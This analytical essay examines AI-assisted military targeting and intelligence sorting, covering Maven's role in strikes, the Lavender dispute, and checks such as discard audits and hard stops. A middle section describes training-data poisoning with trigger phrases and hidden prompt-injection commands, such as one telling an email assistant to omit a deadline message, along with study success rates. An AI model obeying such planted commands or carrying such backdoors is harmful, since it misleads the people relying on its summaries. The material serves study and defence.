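Staff cuts affect the same part of the formula. If a civilian-harm specialist needed half an hour for each target, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. A team of ten could finish in just over six working days, but one person would need more than 12 weeks. The time Maven saved would have been most useful here if the Pentagon had moved the freed staff to checking, but it had instead cut the people whose job was to look for civilians.

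Fast software didn't make the haste at Minab unavoidable. The building couldn't move, American planners had prepared for a war with Iran for decades, and the American and Israeli governments chose the day it began. The military could have checked the entry in any of the preceding years. The Washington Post reported that planners added hundreds of sites in the weeks before the attack, which would have left less time to check the old ones, but it isn't clear whether the school was among the additions. The public evidence also doesn't show whether a slower campaign would have spared the school. It stood beside a real naval base, and planners might have put every building with the same label on the first day's list.

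### Barisha

Unlike in Minab, where the label was wrong before any software used it, the software was apparently right at Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. One night in October 2019, American special forces were raiding the nearby compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation by Shabibi (2026) for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that Maven detected a vehicle on the road about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

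Barakat, one of the three men, later told the American broadcaster NPR that they had finished a day's work at an olive press and bought coffee, and that his friends were taking him home. The attack killed those friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, tore off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results.

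If Barakat's account is true, the detector correctly found a vehicle, which was all it had to do. Somebody then decided that the vehicle was a threat. That is a judgement about the people inside and where they were going, and the detector's box on the screen looks the same whether a van is carrying fighters or olive workers.

Suppose that 20 vehicles passed near the compound during the raid and two carried fighters. A perfect vehicle detector would flag all 20. Its precision would be 100% for vehicles but 10% for enemy vehicles, and a commander who treated every detection as an enemy would be wrong 18 times. Improving an imperfect detector would make this problem worse, because it would find more of the civilian vehicles that tired observers overlook. In Barisha, the vehicle's passengers might have lived if no one had noticed it.

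The commander also had reasons to suspect a vehicle approaching at night, whether a person or Maven noticed it first. Troops were on the ground in hostile territory, and Baghdadi's followers might have come to help him. The public account doesn't include what else the commander saw, how long the decision took or whether anyone described the detection as more than a vehicle. Maven's box may have made the commander more confident than a human observer's report would have, but there is no evidence either way.

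### The Airwars study of Somalia

A single strike can show how a mistake happens, but measuring how often mistakes happen requires records of many strikes. Airwars tried to do this for Somalia, where the United States has been fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab and where Maven arrived in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi's investigation, which Airwars and The Intercept published on 18 November 2026, compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures, which come from Airwars' records of alleged American strikes.

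| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike for about 19.

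The higher rate may partly be chance, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine. Even if the true risk to civilians had been the same in both periods, samples of this size would differ this much roughly one time in four or five. The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be explained by chance, so the important question is what caused it.

A policy change is the most likely main cause. In early 2017, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, according to The Intercept, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Looser rules would likely increase both the number of strikes and the risk to civilians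 from each one.

The timing supports this explanation. New America, a Washington think tank, counted 13 American strikes and raids in 2016, 38 in 2017 and 47 in 2018, Defense One (2019) reports. The count almost tripled in 2017, but Maven arrived only that December. Amnesty International's figures, in Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*, show the surge beginning in April. There were 34 strikes between Trump's declaration and the end of 2017, a pace of about 45 a year. There were 47 in 2018, so the pace barely changed in Maven's first year.

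The number of strikes did rise in 2019. Amnesty counted 24 in January and February alone, and New America had counted 55 by October. Maven could have contributed to the rise, since its purpose was to find more targets and speed up strikes. But by then it had been in Somalia for over a year, and nothing in the published figures favors this explanation over a decision by commanders to attack more often. Airwars' two-year blocks hide the difference between 2018 and 2019. They also combine the quiet year of 2016 with the busy second half of 2017, which makes the change in December 2017 look more abrupt than it was.

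The casualty records are disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that the US Africa Command admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. The command's figures would leave almost nothing to compare. Airwars relies heavily on local reports, which can be wrong, but the command's near-zero figure is hard to believe for hundreds of air strikes and raids. Airwars took over the monitoring from another organisation in spring 2019 and reviewed the older records. Reports of recent strikes may still have been easier to find than reports from 2016, which would make the later period look somewhat worse.

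Little is known about AI's role in individual strikes. On 6 December 2017, a drone attack on a vehicle near the village of Illimey allegedly killed five civilians, according to Defense One, while the United States maintained that the dead belonged to al-Shabaab. Maven reached the American base at Baledogle that same month, but nobody outside the military knows whether it was working on the 6th or had any part in the strike. The Intercept acknowledges that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes it nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw conclusions. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, but only the Pentagon has the data.

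The study does undermine the claim that Maven made strikes safer. Shabibi found no evidence in Somalia of the protection for civilians that supporters of military AI often expect from better detection. The same weakness in the data limits this finding, because Maven could have prevented some deaths while looser rules caused many more.

There is some reason to doubt that the early software was accurate. Manson reports that the first models detected objects correctly less than 30% of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10%. Lekhak and colleagues found the same problem when they moved landmine detectors from Italy to the United States. But Somalia wasn't new terrain for Maven, whose developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more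 of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. Manson adds that the risks of "messing up" were lower there, presumably meaning the risks to the military rather than to people on the ground.

### Lavender

The best-known dispute about human review of machine-generated targets concerns Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army reportedly knew that about 10% of the names were wrong.

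At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If 10% of the names were wrong, 3,700 people on the list would not be militants, and checking the target's sex would remove only the women among them.

The Israeli military contests the account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition. The officers and the military may partly be describing different things, since a unit under pressure can give each name 20 seconds even when the rules require a full examination. Practice may also have varied between units and during the war. Outsiders can't establish how common the short reviews were without records of how long officers spent on each name and how many they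 rejected.

### Where each chain broke

At Minab, the first failure was that the analyst's 2019 note didn't reach the official entry in the target database, and the last was the decision to approve targets despite warnings about old data. A person had correctly recognised the school seven years before the strike, so better image recognition would have helped only if its findings had reached that entry. At Barisha, if the published account is right, the detection was correct and the mistake was treating a vehicle as an enemy. In Gaza, the dispute is about the review between Lavender's list and the strike. For Somalia, the Airwars data show more strikes and more deaths, but they don't show which step failed, because nobody outside the military can tell which strikes Maven helped to choose.

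## How an adversary can exploit machine-sorted data

Armies have long tried to mislead each other, and machine sorting gives them several steps to attack. No public evidence suggests that an enemy arranged the failures at Minab or Barisha.

| Step attacked | In the river case | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The neighbouring army slips misleading examples into the detector's training pictures | Where the developers get their data |
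| Sensing | It disguises its real trucks or sets up inflatable ones | What the detector looks for |
| Open sources | It plants newspaper stories about a flood exercise | Which questions have few reliable answers |
| Reading | It hides a command in a web page, telling a language model to leave out the fuel order | That a model will read the page, and roughly for what task |
| The queue | It sends out false convoys and false messages by the hundred | What scores highly, and how much the analysts can read |

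### Corrupting the training data

An attacker who tampers with training data can choose in advance what a system will miss, without knowing how the finished model works. The attacker only has to get the altered material into the data that developers collect, much of which usually comes from the public web.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much material an attacker would need to poison a language model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally without it.

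Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used here. The attack used only 250 documents, or 0.00016% of that model's training text, so adding clean data did not dilute the attack as expected.

Making a model produce gibberish wouldn't help an adversary hide an army, and any user would notice it. But Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In fine-tuning, a shorter and later stage of training, they got models to answer harmful requests that the models would otherwise have refused. They didn't try to make a model leave a subject out of a summary, which is what an adversary of an intelligence agency would want, but this seems feasible given the other results. However, further training on clean text slowly weakened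 the effect in the German experiment.

These are laboratory results, and the team itself put the documents into the training data. A real attacker would have to get them past the developers' filters, then make sure the trigger appeared in something the agency reads. An army could easily plant the trigger by using the phrase in its own messages.

An adversary may find it easier to exploit systems that learn from analysts' verdicts. Suppose the army in the river case sends fuel trucks to the border every week for a year. The software flags them, analysts correctly dismiss the alerts, and the next version gives fuel trucks a lower score. When the army then sends them for an attack, they score below the cut-off. An audit of the training labels would find nothing wrong, because every label was right when the analysts gave it.

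### Changing what the sensor sees

Decoys are widely used in Ukraine, although the reports mostly document their use rather than how well they work. In November 2026, Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) described cheap inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems. Brüggmann's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (2026) reports that China is supplying more and more of them. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that Russian forces have also set up false air-defence posts beside roads in occupied territory.

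A decoy can also protect real equipment nearby. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* describes dummy weapons that Russian troops place in plain view, close to working equipment that is much better hidden. An analyst who thinks they have found a launcher has less reason to search the trees beside it.

An army can build a decoy knowing only what its enemy hopes to find, but it is much less clear whether decoys fool software. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, raises the possibility that AI systems could mistake mannequins for soldiers. But people fly many of the drones in Ukraine and watch the video themselves, so when a drone hits a dummy, the decoy may have fooled a person rather than software. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, calls the effect on automated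 classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin, who worked in a command post at Pokrovsk, has since founded a company that develops decoys and so has a commercial reason to claim more.

Hiding a real vehicle from a detector with a printed pattern takes much more knowledge. A computer can search for a pattern that pushes the detector's score for the vehicle down. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried this outdoors. They printed patterns on paper, laid them on the roofs of three cars or on the ground around them, and filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building and from a drone 60 metres up. The detector's average scores fell by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern. (The paper's text gives 85% as the upper end, but its own table stops at 80%.)

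A lower score hides a car only if it drops below the cut-off. A car that scored 0.91 would fall to about 0.18 at the top of that range and 0.68 at the bottom. With a cut-off of 0.5, the car would disappear from the screen in the first case but stay in the second.

Du and colleagues had full access to the detector, including its parameters, which is realistic for software that anyone can download but much less so for a classified system. Their roof pattern measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. In a sharp commercial satellite picture, where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, it would shrink to about a dozen pixels and lose most of its detail, so the experiment is better evidence about low-flying drones than about satellites.

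Some of the effect doesn't depend on the pattern's design. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted patterns onto the cars in digital pictures. A standard measure of detection accuracy fell from 56% to 6% with the optimised roof pattern, and to 20% with a random pattern in the same place. By that measure, covering the roof accounts for nearly three-quarters of the drop, although Woo and Lee credit the optimised patterns with most of it. An army that knows nothing about the detector could get much of the benefit from ordinary camouflage.

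Their outdoor figures are identical to those of the 2021 study, so the two papers count as one physical experiment. Physical experiments used to be rare. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), which designed patterns to hide aircraft, notes that several earlier teams had tested their patterns only on a computer.

People can also defeat a detector by behaving in ways its training data did not include. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* describes a trial recounted in a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Researchers from DARPA, a Pentagon agency, spent six days training a sensor to recognise people, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind a stripped fir tree. Root, who set the challenge,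 could hear the two under the box giggling, but the sensor did not detect them. The Marines did not need access to the software, only a rough idea of its training data. The trial was too small to establish a general failure rate, but it shows how different a machine's blind spots can be from a person's.

### Planting stories in open sources

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a new language model, reports that the apparent aim was to influence AI training data rather than reach human readers. A planted story can also reach a chatbot without retraining, when the chatbot searches the web for an answer.

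Audits disagree about how well this works. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed reply, criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Its own audit, in April 2025, put 13 questions to four chatbots, four times in each of two cities. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited the network, but only four answers cited it in support of a false claim.

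Nearly all the citations came in response to very specific questions that closely matched the network's own stories. The researchers attribute them to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They found little evidence that Russia had successfully manipulated the models, but the audit used only 13 questions, too few to rule out manipulation.

In the newest test, run in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). The chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. They let a falsehood pass unchallenged less often than search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often. The remaining quarter isn't comparable with the 5% in the other audit, because NPR also counted muddled answers as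 failures.

These results are fairly reassuring for the general public, but less so for intelligence analysts, who work largely on narrow questions about places that few reliable reporters cover, such as which depot a bridging unit has just left. An adversary can exploit a data void without understanding the model. It needs to find a subject that nobody else has written about, or create one by keeping reporters out of an area, and then supply the only story.

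All the NPR questions were in English, but analysts often search in the adversary's language. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when the researchers asked in Chinese. This suggests that a government that tightly controls its media can influence the answers in its own language, though that is different from a model repeating a planted story.

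The TildeOpen developers excluded the Pravda network's sites from their training data and believed they were the first to filter out state propaganda in this way. Filtering protects the model's training, but not a chatbot that finds the same sites in a live search.

### Hiding commands in documents

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stretch of text, and it can't always distinguish them. If a web page contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker has to know that a model will read the document, and it helps to know what the user has asked for.

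In the largest laboratory test, a public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times (3.2% of attempts), with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may resist better.

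In one scenario that resembles intelligence work, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, but a marketing message contains a hidden command to mark another message, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The user then sees a summary that looks normal. If an agency's model obeyed such a command, an adversary could choose when the agency made an error of omission.

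The participants had advantages a spy would usually lack. They could read the conversation beforehand, knew exactly which action they wanted, and saw whether each attempt had worked. But a low success rate gives limited protection if the attacker can try often. If each of 200 planted documents had an independent 0.5% chance of working, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts aren't independent, since a command that fails once may fail every time. However, some of the participants' strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

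*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports about 15,300 such commands, a few thousand found in two databases of internet servers and the rest in a main collection of 1.2 billion web addresses. Roughly one page in 124,000 in the main collection contained a command. About 70% of the commands were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. The team searched for known phrases and their variants, so it would have missed new wording, as Harvest's keyword search did in the 1960s.

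Most of these commands had nothing to do with espionage. Website operators had written about 80% of those in the main collection. Many were meant to protect content or catch automated visitors, and others were meant to improve somebody's reputation. On one site, about 540 pages contained instructions for models to treat the page as the authoritative source on its subject and trust no other. An agency's software could pick up commands like that by accident while collecting open sources.

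Khodayari and colleagues tested how often 13 models obeyed commands in web pages while summarising them. The highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, which helps a model distinguish a heading from a hidden comment, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Software that converts documents to plain text may therefore make a model more likely to obey commands they contain.

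### Flooding the queue

An attacker who can't hide an important item can surround it with false ones. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed decoy drones along with its armed ones. According to Maurin, the decoys carry a lens that makes them look like armed drones on radar, have reportedly made up half of some swarms, and cost less than $10,000 each. A Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars. A $300,000 missile costs at least 30 times as much as the decoy it shoots down. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500 each, less than the decoys.

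Intelligence analysis is limited by how much analysts have time to read. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* mentions a campaign known as Operation Overload, which flooded analysts with requests to debunk false stories. Each request was easy to send but took much more effort to answer.

The million-item example shows how few false items an adversary might need for a flood. Ten analysts could read 2,400 items a day. If they started at the top of the ranked list, they would reach about 78 of the 100 relevant items. The table shows what would happen if an adversary added false ones.

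| False items added | How they score | Relevant items that analysts reach |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 78 |
| 2,000 | Like genuine relevant items | 69 |
| 2,000 | Higher than everything genuine | 58 |
| 2,400 | Higher than everything genuine | 0 |

In the last row, false items equal to 0.24% of the agency's intake use up the whole day, but the attacker has to know exactly what scores highly. Items that are only as convincing as real ones do less damage to the ranking. However, analysts in the second row would still read about 1,400 false items along with the 69 relevant ones, and might start dismissing both.

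A flood is also hard to keep secret, because a defender who sees a sudden jump in alerts knows that something is happening. If the false items share a source or a phrase, analysts can remove them together, so Maurin's company and others that develop decoys have to make each one different enough to prevent that.

### Deception before machine sorting

Much of this predates machine sorting. In 1944, the Allies wanted Germany to believe that their main landing would come near Calais, not in Normandy. Their plan, Operation Fortitude, used false radio traffic, dummy landing craft, double agents and an invented army group under General George Patton. German commanders already expected a landing at Calais, where the Channel is narrowest, so the deception mostly confirmed what they believed. Germany kept strong forces there for weeks after the Normandy landings of 6 June. The Allies were also reading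 coded German messages, so they could see whether the deception was working.

In 1973, Israel's main problem was its own expectations. Its military intelligence believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had weapons that could counter Israel's air force. Egypt had held repeated exercises along the Suez Canal, and Israel had raised its alert that spring for an attack that didn't come. In early October, Egypt brought troops and bridging equipment to the canal under cover of another exercise. Israel's intelligence chiefs still considered war unlikely until shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

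The information had reached Israeli analysts, and at least one of them interpreted it correctly. Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence branch of Israel's Southern Command, wrote two papers in the first days of October suggesting that the exercise might be a cover for war. His superior judged them not worth passing on.

A program that only counted bridges might have helped, because its count would not have depended on assumptions about Egypt's intentions. But one trained on analysts' verdicts about the earlier exercises would probably have ranked the bridges low, as the fuel trucks were in the river case.

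Machines have exposed deceptions that people would miss. During the Second World War, Kodak produced an infrared colour film on which living leaves looked different from green paint, so aerial photographs could reveal camouflage that looked like trees to the naked eye. In the 2026 NPR test, researchers asked how many people had signed a Taiwanese petition for the president's resignation. ChatGPT's answer included a note that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. A hurried analyst might have copied the numbers without checking their source.

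Three things have changed since Fortitude. If the target uses software that anyone can buy or download, an adversary can now practise on its own copy, which the Allies could not do with German officers. A trick that works on one copy of a program will also tend to work on every other copy, whereas officers in different headquarters might react differently to the same dummy tank. Finally, hidden commands have no close equivalent in older deception. A forged report can mislead a human analyst about the enemy, but an instruction in it to ignore the other reports would only make the analyst suspicious.

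### One filter or three desks

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call the second of these changes "algorithmic monoculture". They argue that when everyone uses similar AI systems, an organisation loses the variety of thinking it needs to recognise deception and surprise. Their argument is conceptual, but a simple calculation shows when it holds.

Suppose three analysis desks read the same material, and each misses 20% of the relevant items. If they miss items independently, all three miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Now suppose the agency puts a filter in front of them that misses 5%. The filter misses a quarter as many relevant items as any single desk, but none of the desks see the items it misses. The agency therefore loses about six times as many relevant items as before, even if the desks catch every one that the filter passes.

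Real desks aren't independent, however. Their analysts may have taken the same courses and read one another's reports, and may share an assumption, as many did in Israel in 1973. Let s be the share of relevant items that all three desks miss for the same reason, and let r be the rate at which each desk independently misses the others. If each desk still misses 20% in total, then:

s + (1 − s) × r = 0.2

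share missed by all three desks = s + (1 − s) × r³

| Missed by all desks for a shared reason | Missed by all desks, reading everything | Missed by the filter alone | Missed by the filter or by all desks behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 5% | 5.8% |
| 2% | 2.6% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 5% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 5% | 14.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 24% |

The advantage of three desks shrinks quickly as they share more of their misses. Once all three miss about 4.6% of the relevant items for a shared reason, they lose as many items as the filter does, and above that rate they lose more. In the last row they make exactly the same mistakes, so the second and third desks catch nothing that the first one misses.

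That comparison favours the filter because it leaves out the desks that read what the filter passes. The last column includes them but assumes that they miss the same share as before, so the filter can only add to the losses. The filter could still reduce losses by giving analysts more time. In the 10% row, the desks alone lose 10.1% of the items. If a shorter reading list cut each desk's misses from 20% to 10%, including 4% that all of them shared, the filter and the desks together would lose 8.8%. The calculation also understates the losses of the desks alone, because it assumes that they could read everything without a filter, which no modern agency can do.

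An adversary changes these figures because it doesn't choose its items at random. Suppose the 5% the filter misses are all launchers under trees. An army that learns this can put every launcher under trees, and the filter will then miss 100% of them. To hide from three desks with different methods, the army would have to find a place that all three overlook. A shared assumption, like the German belief that the Allies would land at Calais, creates such a place.

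### When a blind spot is exploitable

Every way of sorting misses something, but many misses are of no use to an adversary. An adversary can exploit a blind spot when it is stable, discoverable, and unnoticed by the defender.

A blind spot differs from random error because it is stable, so an adversary can plan around it. Suppose that one detector misses 30% of launchers at random, and another misses the 30% that stand under trees. Their detection rates are the same. An army with ten launchers has about a 0.0006% chance of getting them all past the first detector, but it can hide them all from the second by parking them under trees. The blind spot also has to last until the army needs it. A software update, a new sensor or the loss of leaves in autumn could end it.

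An adversary usually needs feedback to discover a blind spot. The Allies got it in 1944 by reading German messages. Maurin describes a small case from January 2025 near Pokrovsk, where Ukrainian soldiers weren't sure who held a trench. Knowing that the Russians were listening, Maurin faked a radio call for help from the trench. Two minutes later, a drone filmed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker to check. Their response showed that the Russians held the trench and acted on what they heard.

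Much of the laboratory evidence depends on giving the attacker this kind of feedback. Du's team had the detector, and the competitors in the hidden-command test saw every response. A foreign service that plants a command in a web page normally can't see the summary on an analyst's screen, so it doesn't know whether the command worked or how to improve the next one. It can learn more if the agency uses a commercial model that the service can also test, or if the agency's side reacts visibly, for instance by bombing some decoys and ignoring others. An attacker who has corrupted the training data knows the trigger but can't be sure that the behaviour survived later training.

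The defender's ignorance is the easiest of the three conditions to lose. After the Marines' trial, DARPA could have added somersaults and cardboard boxes to the training data. Maurin expects a new decoy to work best at first, because a system will recognise it once trained on confirmed examples. A defender who spots a trick can also keep quiet about it. Britain secretly caught and turned Germany's spies, and Germany went on trusting their reports throughout Fortitude.

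But defenders seldom see what their software has missed, because nobody reads the items below the cut-off. The army in the river case could keep its field hospitals hidden under the trees for years, until an analyst opened some of the discarded pictures of the wood.

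## Checks that could catch the failures

Opening discarded items at random is the most direct but slowest way to find out what software misses. In the million-item example, the software left 989,911 items unflagged, ten of them relevant. An agency would have to read about 99,000 unflagged items to expect to find one relevant item. At two minutes an item, that would take ten analysts 41 working days, and they would still have a 35% chance of finding nothing.

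### Auditing the discards

Lawyers have a similar problem in large lawsuits, when they use software to pick out relevant documents and must show that they haven't missed many. They call the share of relevant documents among the discards "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), many lawyers became fixated on samples of 2,399 documents, because sampling that many estimates elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. But 2% of the agency's discards would be nearly 20,000 items. Even if a sample of 2,399 contained nothing relevant, more than 1,200 relevant items could remain, and the detection rate could be as low as 7%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that samples of this size may reveal a major failure "but cannot guarantee success".

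Some reviewers stop after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) notes that this often leaves them short of the usual target of finding 95% of the relevant documents. Others sample the documents the software has discarded, retrain the software if the sample contains anything relevant, and repeat until a sample contains nothing relevant. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this procedure tends to stop on a lucky sample. If the software has missed 400 relevant documents, a sample of 2,399 discards would contain none of them 38% of the time. After five such samples, the chance that at least one contained none of them would be 91%, even if retraining hadn't improved the software.

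An agency can do much better by choosing which discards to read. The table shows what analysts could expect to find in 1,000 discards, which would take about 33 hours to read. It uses the same bell curves as before and assumes that analysts recognise every relevant item they open.

| Which 1,000 discards they read | Relevant items they should expect to find, out of ten |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 0.01 |
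| Those just below the cut-off | 0.6 |
| Those that a second, independent model ranks highest | 7 |

Reading the items that scored just below the cut-off finds near misses but not blind spots, because a detector that can't recognise hospitals under trees may give them scores close to zero. A second model can find those hospitals, but only if it makes different errors from the first. A copy of the first model would rank the discards in the same order, so it would do no better than reading just below the cut-off.

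Models from different suppliers can still make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second model for the river case should therefore use other evidence, such as radar pictures or the movements of ambulances. Reading its choices would also take analysts' time away from the main list. If the ten analysts spent 1,000 of their 2,400 daily readings on those choices, they would lose five or six relevant items from the main list and gain about seven from the discards. The daily net gain is small, but those seven items would show the developers what the first model misses.

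Comparing the results of two models can also help estimate how many items both missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose model A finds 90 relevant items, model B finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. B has found 80% of A's items, and if it finds 80% of all relevant items, there must be 100. Together the models have found 98, so two are missing. Chao's estimator is a related method. The estimate is too low when the models tend to miss the same items. If both miss the ten hospitals under trees, and B finds 80 of A's 90 items and nothing else, the formula gives a total of 90, with none missing.

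American law requires laboratories that screen cervical smears to mix random and targeted checks. Someone must recheck at least 10% of the cases that the first reader judged negative, including some chosen at random and some from patients at higher risk. This is practical for a laboratory because people read all the slides anyway. For the agency, 10% of the discards would be the same 99,000 items, so it would have to rely much more on targeted checks.

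### Planting test items

Seeding (adding items whose correct answer is already known) measures the detection rate with far less work. If an agency runs 200 pictures of known field hospitals through its detector and the detector flags 180, the estimated detection rate is 90%. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200), or about two percentage points, so the true rate for such pictures is probably between 86% and 94%. A program can count how many of the pictures scored above the cut-off, so no analyst has to read anything.

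The result applies only to the kinds of item in the test. If all 200 hospitals stand in open fields, the agency learns nothing about hospitals under trees. Dividing the 200 equally among ten kinds of site would leave 20 of each and raise the standard error for each kind to about seven points. Someone also has to think of the right kinds to test. Cases discovered by other means can give agencies some help with this. When a spy or a captured document reveals a hospital in a wood, staff can check whether the detector flagged old pictures of that wood.

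Test items can measure the analysts too. Many airports project pictures of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this shows screeners threats more often, gives them regular feedback and records how well they perform. In the million-item example, 180 flagged test items would add six hours of reading and raise the share of relevant items on the list from 0.9% to 2.6%.

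Seeding is a good way to measure a team, but it is less clear that planted items make people better at finding real ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each case. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of experiments on seven possible remedies for missed rare targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more often when those targets earned more than common ones, but rarity still influenced them more than the reward did.

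Seeding is also riskier here than in airports, because an invented missile launcher that stays in the system could become a real target. The software has to reveal each test item as soon as the analyst responds and keep it out of every other database. A single leak might also lead commanders to distrust the whole list.

### Hard stops, live links and search coverage

At Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed general warnings about old data. A hard stop is more difficult to ignore, because the interface won't pass a target on until somebody has met a condition. A good condition is that a named person has compared the database entry with a recent picture and recorded what the building is used for now. Requiring only the picture wouldn't be enough, because a hurried reviewer could attach one without looking at it. If each comparison took five minutes, 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours,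 or a little over four hours for 20 people.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested the idea in medicine in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert* (2010). They randomly assigned almost 2,000 American clinicians to either the usual procedure or a system that nearly blocked them from ordering a dangerous combination of two drugs. Clinicians gave up the order in 57% of cases with the alert and 14% without it, but the researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

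Both results probably apply to targeting. A stop changes behaviour much more than a warning does, and it will sometimes block the right action. An emergency override would reduce that harm if it required a name and a written reason. If people could override the stop with a single click, they would soon treat it as another warning.

A hard stop works only if the database records that an entry is in doubt. The 2019 note about the school never reached the target database. A link to the database would let such a note mark the entry as disputed, which could trigger the stop until the responsible agency settled the matter. The note shouldn't rewrite the entry automatically, because a mistaken analyst, or an adversary who had gained access, could then erase a real target. Without enough staff to resolve disputes, the disputed entries would pile up and commanders would start overriding the stops.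 No published trial has measured how well this kind of link works, but it addresses the earliest known failure at Minab.

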